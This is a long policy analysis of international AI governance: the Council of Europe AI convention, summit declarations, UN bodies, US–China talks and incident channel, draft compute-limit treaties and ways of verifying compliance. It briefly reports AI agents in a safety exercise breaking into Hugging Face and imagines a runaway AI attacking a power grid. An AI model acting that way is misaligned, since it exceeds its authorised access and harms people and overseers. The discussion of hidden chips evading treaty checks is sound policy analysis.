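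The World Economic Forum argues that cooperation is moving from global institutions to smaller, more flexible groups. One example is a trade and investment partnership that 14 economies launched in September 2025. A general shift of this kind would support the view that governments are replacing treaties with other arrangements. But the Forum's barometer mostly measures flows and outcomes, and does not record whether a government agreement led to them. A rise in services trade, for example, could result from a new partnership or from faster internet connections.

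The barometer's opinion surveys are also mixed. Of 171 experts from the Forum's network, 85% thought the world was less cooperative in 2025 than in 2024. But 57% of about 800 business executives did not think overall conditions for their companies had worsened.

### How a treaty network can thicken as treaty-making slows

Treaties can suggest growing cooperation if researchers measure the ties that treaties create. In *What does Network Analysis teach us about International Environmental Cooperation?* (2021), Carattini, Fankhauser and colleagues studied environmental treaties in ECOLEX, a database of environmental law. ECOLEX had 1,998 treaties, but most lacked important dates, so the researchers used 546 signed between 1948 and 2015.

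They linked two countries only if both had joined more of the same treaties than chance would explain. To estimate what chance would produce, they kept the number of treaties each country had joined but shuffled which ones. They also weighted each link by the number of shared treaties, counting treaties with many members less.

A statistically significant network first appeared in 1971, with 37 countries in 12 separate groups, most of them regional. By the early 1980s it had 157 countries in a single group, and it grew fastest in the 1990s. Links between countries also became more direct. The UN held its first major environmental conference in 1972, but removing UN-sponsored treaties barely changed the overall trend. For air and climate, however, there was no significant network without them.

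The abstract describes a network that has grown continuously in strength since the early 1970s, which is true of the average strength of links. The number of links levelled off around 2000, by which time nearly every pair of countries was linked. Density, the share of possible pairs with a link, therefore had little room to rise after 2000, which makes it a poor indicator of cooperation in that period.

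The test for chance may also be easy to pass. Suppose two countries each belong to 76 of 500 treaties. They would share about 12 by chance. If both have joined the same 40 global conventions, that is enough to link them, even if they have never worked together directly. A few treaties with very many members could therefore link most of the world's countries.

The network can also keep growing denser when countries make new treaties more slowly, because old treaties stay in it. Suppose six countries form 15 pairs, and each new treaty has three members and so creates three ties, one between each pair of members.

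| Decade | New treaties | Treaties in the network | Ties | Ties per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.8 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 18 | 1.2 |
| Third | 1 | 7 | 21 | 1.4 |
| Fourth | 0 | 7 | 42 | 2.8 |

Over the first three decades, treaty-making falls by three-quarters but ties per pair rise by 75%, because treaty-making is a flow of new treaties and ties are a stock that accumulates. In the fourth decade, nobody makes a new treaty, but one more country joins each of the seven existing ones. Going from three members to four doubles the pairs each treaty connects from three to six, so the number of ties also doubles. The increase would be smaller by Carattini and colleagues' measure of strength, which gives large treaties less weight.

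Late joiners also affect the real data. The average country belonged to 30 of the environmental treaties in 1992 and 76 in 2008, although the number of new treaties fell during several of those years. The network can therefore grow denser while countries make fewer new treaties. A denser network may help countries share information and build trust, but it doesn't show that they are still willing to make new commitments.

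### What each measure captures

The two general indexes don't cover most of the fall in treaty-making, which began around 2001, because their data start in 2012 and 2013. The Global Treaty Database ends in 2020, so they overlap with it for only about eight years. During those years, states mostly stayed in existing institutions but made few new treaties, and conflict became harder to contain. This is consistent with states maintaining old commitments better than they make new ones, although none of these measures was designed to test that idea.

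| Measure | What it counts | Recent direction | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaties | Binding agreements signed each year | Down since about 2001 | Informal cooperation and what treaties require |
| Trade between countries | Exports between each pair | Goods trade grew slightly slower than the world economy in 2024 | Companies may trade more without governments cooperating more |
| UN voting | How often two countries vote alike | Unclear from raw agreement, because the agenda changes | Disputes that never come to a vote |
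| Multilateralism Index | 45 indicators of participation, performance and inclusivity | From 2013 to 2023, participation up except in trade; performance down | Whether members support the institutions they belong to |
| Global Cooperation Barometer | 41 metrics of international flows and outcomes | Steady overall in 2024; peace and security down | Whether governments or markets and technology caused the change |
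| Environmental treaty network | Ties between countries that share treaties | Denser until about 2000; stronger ties up to 2015 | A slowdown in new treaties |

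## Applying the tests to the AI agreements made so far

None of these measures covers AI agreements separately. There are few enough of them to examine one at a time, with seven questions drawn from the earlier tests:

1. Is it binding?
2. Would a treaty register list it?
3. How much frontier AI development do its members account for?
4. What does it require that members would not do anyway?
5. How does anyone check compliance?
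6. What does a breach cost?
7. How easily can a member leave?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. There is no agreed figure for each country's share of their development. Chatham House reports that the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI. It gives $110 billion for private investment in the United States and $98 billion for investment in China in 2025. The two figures may not count the same things, but they suggest that an agreement leaving out one of the two countries misses roughly half of their combined spending. It is therefore good enough to test coverage crudely, by checking whether an agreement includes both countries, one or neither.

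### The Council of Europe convention

The first binding treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. According to the Council, a committee began studying in 2019 whether such a treaty was feasible. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the EU and 11 states outside the Council, including the United States, joined the drafting. Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature that September.

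By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from states that are. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, but 15 of the Council's 19 other members have. The convention gained one ratification in its first two years, compared with sixty for the high seas treaty over the same period of its life.

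The convention asks governments to make sure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its rules apply to public bodies and to companies acting on their behalf, according to SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов'язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. For all other companies, each party can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose the other measures.

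The convention doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption matters a lot for frontier AI, because a model can do damage before its developer releases it. In 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. It is debatable whether the convention would cover an incident like that, even if the United States ratified it.

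The convention has little depth for its only party so far, the EU. The EU declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies through its AI Act, which it passed two years before ratifying the convention. Ratification might still make the Act harder to weaken, since weakening it would risk breaching the convention. A country with no AI law would have to do more to comply.

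Parties must report to a Conference of the Parties on their own compliance. Portfolio describes the Conference as neither a court nor an authority that can impose sanctions. A party can leave by giving about three months' notice.

The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". Its form is binding, but for now it works mainly as a signal, because none of its institutions have started work. Governments that sign get credit for supporting the first binding AI treaty without having to change their laws right away. Their one duty on signing, under article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is not to defeat the AI treaty's object and purpose while they decide whether to ratify.

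Portfolio suggests two reasons why so few have ratified. Approval at home takes time, and governments may be wary of a conference that could gradually settle what the convention requires of them. Slow procedure can't be the whole explanation, because the states that quickly ratified the high seas treaty also had to go through parliaments and ministries.

### Who signed the summit declarations

Governments have also issued a joint text at each of four AI summits. None of the texts is binding.

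| Summit | Endorsed by | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | none of the leading AI states |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | about 60 countries | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | about 90 countries and organisations | none of the leading AI states |

At Bletchley, both the United States and China accepted that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, and his government refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain refused for nearly the opposite reason, because it thought the text was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but its delegation rejected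 global governance of AI at the same summit.

The number of endorsements tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but that alone doesn't show progress, because the subject also changed. Bletchley was mainly about the dangers of frontier models, while New Delhi put more emphasis on spreading AI's benefits and on voluntary cooperation. A government could endorse all four texts without changing anything it was doing. There was nothing to inspect or withdraw from, and a government that disliked the next text could decline to sign it, as the United States did in Paris.

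Bletchley did result in practical cooperation. It led to an international scientific report on AI safety, and Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models. But neither the report nor the institutes can require a company to do anything.

### The UN's AI panel and its weapons talks

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI.

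The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue by resolution, so they don't appear in any treaty register. Every UN member can take part in the dialogue, so it has complete coverage of frontier development. Its depth is zero because it doesn't require members to do anything. The panel's reports could have an indirect effect if they help governments agree on the risks. The United States objected even to that modest role, and voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. Chatham House adds that the UN usually works by consensus, which tends to reduce texts to whatever the least willing government will accept.

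The need for consensus has also delayed the UN's talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. Governments have held these talks since 2014 under the same convention on conventional weapons whose members couldn't agree to negotiate on cluster munitions in 2006. More than 120 governments want a binding treaty, but any one member can block it by objecting.

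The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The negotiators only had to draw up "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding, in time for the convention's review conference that November. Even if they had agreed on every element, governments would still have had to negotiate and ratify a treaty, so the Secretary-General's deadline was out of reach well before the end of the year.

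The talks could still succeed. In 1995 members of the same convention agreed on a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had widely adopted them. If negotiators also chose a protocol for autonomous weapons, a count of new numbered treaties would leave out what might be the most important AI agreement yet, just as it leaves out the Paris Agreement.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

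American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks ended without a joint statement or concrete decisions, according to China-US Focus (2024). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China announced a new AI dialogue with the United States after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). That September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

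Trump and Xi then met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House described the same arrangement in almost the same words but called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.

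The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use this term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and the ministry kept writing "AI". This minor disagreement shows that the two governments published separate descriptions rather than signing a shared text.

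For that reason, a treaty register would probably record nothing. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in a signed memorandum in 1963, and the UN Treaty Series includes it. A channel between two rivals for preventing a dangerous misunderstanding therefore counted as one treaty in 1963 and as none in 2026, mostly because the paperwork differed.

The new channel's usefulness depends on details that neither government has published. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first need to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. An AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious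 physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Much of this is a coordination problem, like choosing a postal format. If a runaway American AI system accidentally attacked a Chinese power grid, both countries would want China to know that it was not an act of war. But a warning can also reveal what a country's most advanced models can do, or embarrass one of its leading companies, so each side will sometimes be tempted to keep quiet, and the other may never find out. Leaving is also easy, because a government can just stop answering. China suspended climate talks and several military channels with the United States in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi,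 then House speaker, visited Taiwan.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether this meeting was the "next exchange" that both governments had promised for that month.

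Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Until China describes the commitment in similar terms, it would be unwise to assume that both sides accept Bessent's version.

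### The White House accord with six companies

On 29 September 2026, four days after the Washington summit ended, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

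It would not be an international agreement even if it were binding, because the US government made it with private American companies rather than with another state. It gives no other government the right to see the audits or to object if a company ignores them.

Most of the companies that signed the accord build frontier models, which is one advantage it has over the Council of Europe convention. The accord could also become part of an international arrangement. If China obtained similar promises from its own developers, and the two governments promised each other to keep both sets in place, their agreement could be a treaty.

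### What a plain count would report

The table brings together the answers for the five international instruments.

| | Council of Europe convention | Summit declarations | UN panel and dialogue | Autonomous weapons talks | US–China dialogue and channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding?** | Once in force | No | No | Undecided | No |
| **In the UN Treaty Series?** | Not yet | No | No | No | No |
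| **Leading AI states** | Neither; US has signed | Both at Bletchley and New Delhi | Both, as UN members | Both take part | Both |
| **Extra demands** | Few for the EU | None | None | None yet | Warnings of serious incidents |
| **Checks** | Parties' own reports | None | None | None yet | None published |
| **Cost of a breach** | Criticism | Criticism | Nothing to breach | Nothing to breach | Loss of trust |
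| **Leaving** | About three months' notice | Refuse the next text | Stop attending | Stop attending | Stop answering |

Of the AI agreements made so far, a count by date of adoption would include only the Council of Europe's convention. A count based on the UN Treaty Series would include none, because the convention isn't in force. The UN Secretary-General's list would leave it out even after it enters into force, because the Council of Europe is the convention's official keeper.

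If Iceland, Norway, Montenegro and Uruguay ratified next, the convention would enter into force and the count in the Treaty Series would rise from zero to one, although none of the four is home to a leading frontier developer. If the United States then ratified, the convention's coverage would rise from almost nothing to perhaps half of the world's frontier development, but the count would stay at one.

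So a count would give full credit to a convention that binds few frontier developers and would leave out the only regular contact between the two leading states. It would also miss AI rules inside treaties on other subjects. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020 between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore has an article on AI, but a database that allows one subject per treaty would probably put it under trade. New institutions could also distort the total. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and a charter founding it would add one to the count even if the organisation had no power over any developer.

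Counting meetings and declarations instead of treaties wouldn't solve the problem, because the Geneva talks of 2024 would count as much as a working incident channel, and the four summits would outnumber everything else.

### Whether declarations lead to treaties or replace them

Some people see declarations and dialogues as early steps towards binding rules. A voluntary plan on illegal fishing, for example, preceded a binding agreement on port inspections. On a smaller scale, the Council of Europe's AI convention takes its definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose AI principles are not binding. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks US–China talks could build confidence and help each government understand the risks, but he also thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The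 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the process to take at least one to two years. It predicts a flexible set of technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, rather than a single arms-control treaty.

Others want the talks to stay informal. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation. It would exclude export controls from the talks and send technical experts along with senior officials. On this view, the dialogue should not be judged by whether it ends in a treaty.

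The more pessimistic view is that declarations take the place of binding rules. They let governments show concern while giving up almost nothing. Jimoh makes a similar point about signing the convention. Chatham House argues that neither leading power will accept enforceable limits at present, because the United States has no reason to constrain its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home, and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. It thinks durable rules may come only after a crisis.

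It is too early to conclude that the optimists are wrong. The fishing plan took eight years to lead to a treaty, and only three years have passed since Bletchley. But if the summits were steps towards binding rules, we would expect their texts to become more specific, and they haven't. The US–China talks have become slightly more specific, moving from an exchange of views in 2024 to a planned channel with a defined purpose.

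There isn't much evidence for replacement either. A declaration can replace a treaty only if governments were willing to make the treaty, and the American government has shown no sign of that for frontier AI. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Autonomous weapons are a better candidate for replacement, because most governments in the talks on them have asked for a binding treaty. If those talks end in a voluntary code, it will be a fallback, like the guidelines on space debris.

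## Judging from the record whether a binding AI treaty is feasible

No AI agreement so far limits how powerful a model anyone may build. Precedents can help us judge whether governments might agree on a binding treaty that does, but the answer depends heavily on which precedents we use.

### Choosing comparison cases

The record of all multilateral treaties since 2000 looks bleak. States have deposited fewer than one new treaty a year with the UN since 2020, and of the four large negotiations discussed earlier, only the one on high seas biodiversity has led to a treaty in force. But the number of new treaties doesn't show how often negotiations fail, because five new treaties could result from six attempts or from sixty.

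Most of those negotiations also involved nearly every government in the world. A treaty on frontier AI could start with two, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) adds that the two governments disagree about how much say the UN should have, which is another reason to look at agreements among a few states. A good comparison case would have these features:

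- A few rival states account for most of the activity.
- Each could gain an advantage by breaking the rules in secret.
- The technology could do enormous harm, including to countries that don't have it.
- A limit would be expensive for a powerful industry.

Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mostly have the first three features but not the last. The Montreal Protocol did restrict an industry, though a much smaller one. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who has helped draft an AI treaty, writes that the CFC market was worth about $10 billion at the time, while the chip company Nvidia is worth $4 trillion. This exaggerates the gap because it compares the size of a market with the value of a company's shares. Annual spending is a fairer comparison, and Chatham House cites an industry estimate that large cloud companies' capital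 spending in 2026 will be $527 billion, about 50 times the CFC market before adjusting for inflation.

### Five treaties on dangerous weapons

The table shows five treaties that resemble a frontier AI agreement more closely than the average treaty does.

| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | In force | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | 1958 | 1963 | 1963 | None in the text, but countries could detect each other's tests from a distance | The United States, Soviet Union and Britain moved their tests underground |
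| Nuclear Non-Proliferation | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | International inspectors check members without nuclear weapons | Nine countries now have nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons | 1969 | 1972 | 1975 | None | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Chemical Weapons | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 | Declarations and inspections, including at private factories | Members had destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
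| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1994 | 1996 | No | A worldwide network of sensors | Only North Korea openly tested from 1999 to 2025 |

Choosing a starting date for negotiations takes some judgment. The non-proliferation talks took about three years counting from the first formal drafts, but nearly seven counting from the 1961 UN resolution that called for a treaty.

Rivalry did not prevent these agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They signed the next two treaties during the Vietnam War, in which they backed opposite sides. Only the last two treaties came after the Cold War.

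The Partial Test Ban covered only the nuclear tests that each side could observe. The United States and the Soviet Union had also wanted to ban underground tests, which are hard to tell apart from earthquakes. The United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union offered only two or three, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. An AI treaty might likewise cover only what each side can observe, such as the largest data centres.

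The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest match for AI because it involves inspections of private industry, and it took the longest to negotiate. The Comprehensive Test Ban can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. A treaty between two countries wouldn't have to wait for so many ratifications.

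Five cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. Four of the five treaties are in force, but even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 28% to 99%. They aren't a random sample, because all five negotiations ended in a signed treaty. The list leaves out the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear weapons under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. It also leaves out a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear bombs, which diplomats have discussed since the 1990s without starting serious negotiations.

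### Ten doublings in one negotiation

WHO members agreed to negotiate a pandemic agreement on 1 December 2021 and adopted one on 20 May 2025, about 41 months later. AI changes a lot in that time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can do by how long a skilled person would take. If that length doubles every four months, it doubles about ten times in 41 months, a roughly thousandfold increase.

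Four months is only one estimate of the doubling time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used tasks that models complete half the time, estimated 89 days for the period since 2024 and about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

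| Doubling time | Doublings in 41 months | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 14 | about 16,000 times |
| 4 months | 10 | about 1,000 times |
| 7 months | 6 | about 60 times |

These extrapolations go well beyond what anyone can measure. METR considers its results unreliable above 16 hours, a level leading models had already reached by spring 2026. Ten more doublings from 16 hours would mean tasks that take a person about eight years of full-time work. The measurements also come mostly from software tasks, and a system that completes such tasks half the time can't necessarily do a job. Even at the slowest of the three rates, though, AI would be far more capable at the end of negotiations than at the start.

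Faster progress would also make a limit on computing power outdated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 43 over 41 months. A model that needed 100,000 chips when talks began would need about 2,300 when they ended, assuming the same chips and training time. The treaty would therefore need a way to lower the limit without renegotiation.

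States can move much faster after a shock. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them, and it entered into force the following month. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would have doubled about once between the accident and the convention's adoption.

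Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that rivals can cooperate deeply and quickly after a scare. The treaties that followed such shocks are a little less encouraging. The Chernobyl convention required states to share information but didn't limit their reactors, and its drafters could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. The test ban that followed the missile crisis did limit weapons, but diplomats had been working on it since 1958. A shock might therefore quickly produce a treaty on reporting AI incidents, but a quick limit on training would probably require a detailed draft in advance.

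### What a draft treaty would require

Several groups have written such drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took some of its principles from the non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more recent and much more detailed. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers believe that superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at everything) could cause human extinction.

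An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Its limits use FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model freely.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal.

The top limit is low, at about a quarter of the computation used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Any group of more than 16 advanced chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence, because developers would otherwise use better algorithms to get around the limits on computation. Penalties would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and countries could go further to disrupt a dangerous project.

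Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months. An agreement between the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before a third country caught up, so they want nearly every state to join eventually. They acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead, risking leaks of secrets and imposing costs on industry. They also write that the political will doesn't yet exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

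Experts don't agree on where to set a limit on training computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them specify a limit, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest.

### Checking compliance

Inspectors would have to check what known data centres are doing and look for hidden ones. Much of the recent research is about known data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check them: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The methods that rely on people could be used fairly soon, but those that rely on hardware would be too easy to cheat until much more research is done.

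Other work supports this division. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready for use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. MIRI's draft (*Article VII*) would therefore combine inspectors with tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of what a group of chips does without needing a processor that both sides trust, but it doesn't cover undeclared chips.

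Hidden data centres are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and the equipment to produce them. Chips that already exist are harder to find, and finding them becomes much harder as the number needed for a dangerous project falls. A negotiation that lasts several years therefore makes the eventual treaty harder to verify.

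Governments could test some of these methods without a treaty. The United States already restricts chip exports and wants to know where exported chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that export checks could serve as a trial run for a broader agreement. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server.

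### Why rivals might refuse or cheat

The case against a treaty starts with the great-power deadlock that Kravik described, and AI adds a dispute over relative power. In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan starts with a deal between the United States and China under which companies would publish their AI research, allowing others to catch up.

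Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to China are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Better verification can't fix this, because the two sides would be arguing about what the rules should be.

They could also argue about who changes the rules. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says that Plan A explains in detail how to make computing visible but has no real decision procedures. MIRI's executive council would only partly address this, because it has two members and neither can outvote the other.

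Countries may also be tempted to cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, claims that China wants AI arms control because it intends to break the rules while American law makes companies follow them. This claim is not evidence of China's intentions, but the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that such cheating can happen. Chatham House, by contrast, claims that China could not accept inspections of confidential models. If both are right, China would sign only a treaty without inspections, the kind the United States should want least.

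Governments may also be unable to police their own companies. Chatham House reports that Britain promised its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. The limited evidence on existing treaties suggests that reporting and monitoring without penalties rarely change behaviour outside trade and finance. Yet penalties would be harder to impose on the United States or China than on almost any other country.

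### Why they might agree

The case for a treaty is that AI is in some ways better suited to one than plastics or pandemics are. Only two governments need to agree at first. Frontier models depend on scarce chips and large data centres, which are much easier to find than a laboratory growing anthrax. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.

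The remaining 1% would matter more under MIRI's draft than under Plan A. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects that Plan A would allow. MIRI's draft would stop the open projects, so even a slow secret project could eventually overtake them.

Kokotajlo also thinks shared danger should make cheating less attractive than it was with nuclear weapons. A country's own AI might harm it, which its own bombs are very unlikely to do. The arms-limit table from the start of the report can show how much difference this makes. Suppose each country that breaks the limit risks losing control of its AI, which would leave both countries with a payoff of −6. The numbers below are A's average payoffs.

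| Risk for each country that breaks the limit | B keeps the limit: A keeps it / breaks it | B breaks the limit: A keeps it / breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 / 4 | 1 / 2 |
| 11% | 3 / 2.9 | 0.2 / 0.3 |
| 20% | 3 / 2 | −0.4 / −0.9 |

The first row has the original payoffs, so A still breaks the limit. At 11%, A does best by copying B, so a treaty could succeed if it reassured each side that the other was complying. At 20%, A does better by keeping the limit even if B breaks it. A worse catastrophe would lower these thresholds.

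The risk that leaders believe in is what matters here. President Trump said after meeting President Xi in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). A leader who sees AI mainly as a race to win is in the first row of the table, whatever the true risk.

David Manheim argues in *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* that countries with clear, largely shared goals end up with strong treaties and can settle the details during negotiations. He cites the pandemic agreement as a failure because its supporters wanted everything from fairer access to vaccines to stronger health systems. In the case of nuclear weapons, which he considers a success, governments agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war, and over several decades they negotiated separate treaties on testing, proliferation and the size of arsenals.

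He argues persuasively that a treaty can begin without an agreed FLOP limit, but his nuclear example also shows how slow the process can be. As he notes, the Soviet Union answered the Baruch Plan with a proposal that had the same goal, but the two sides couldn't agree on how to reach it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years later. The American and Chinese governments also probably do not share the goal of preventing superintelligence. They have agreed that AI carries risks, which is a much weaker position.

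### What companies and governments said in 2026

Some people building frontier AI have asked for international limits on its pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

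Meta's own chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried in an essay on 22 November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a vastly smarter AI and said researchers would have to leave their default path. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

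These statements weaken the argument that industry would never accept a limit, but they don't commit any company to one. A company that asks for a global slowdown doesn't have to give anything up until its rivals agree to slow down too.

The American government's response has been mixed. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". But according to Frudd, Trump also told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent afterwards announced an understanding on military AI, but VOA reports that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

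Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, The Straits Times reported. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the AI race. The two governments seem willing to reduce the risk of accidents while they compete, but neither has offered to slow down so far.

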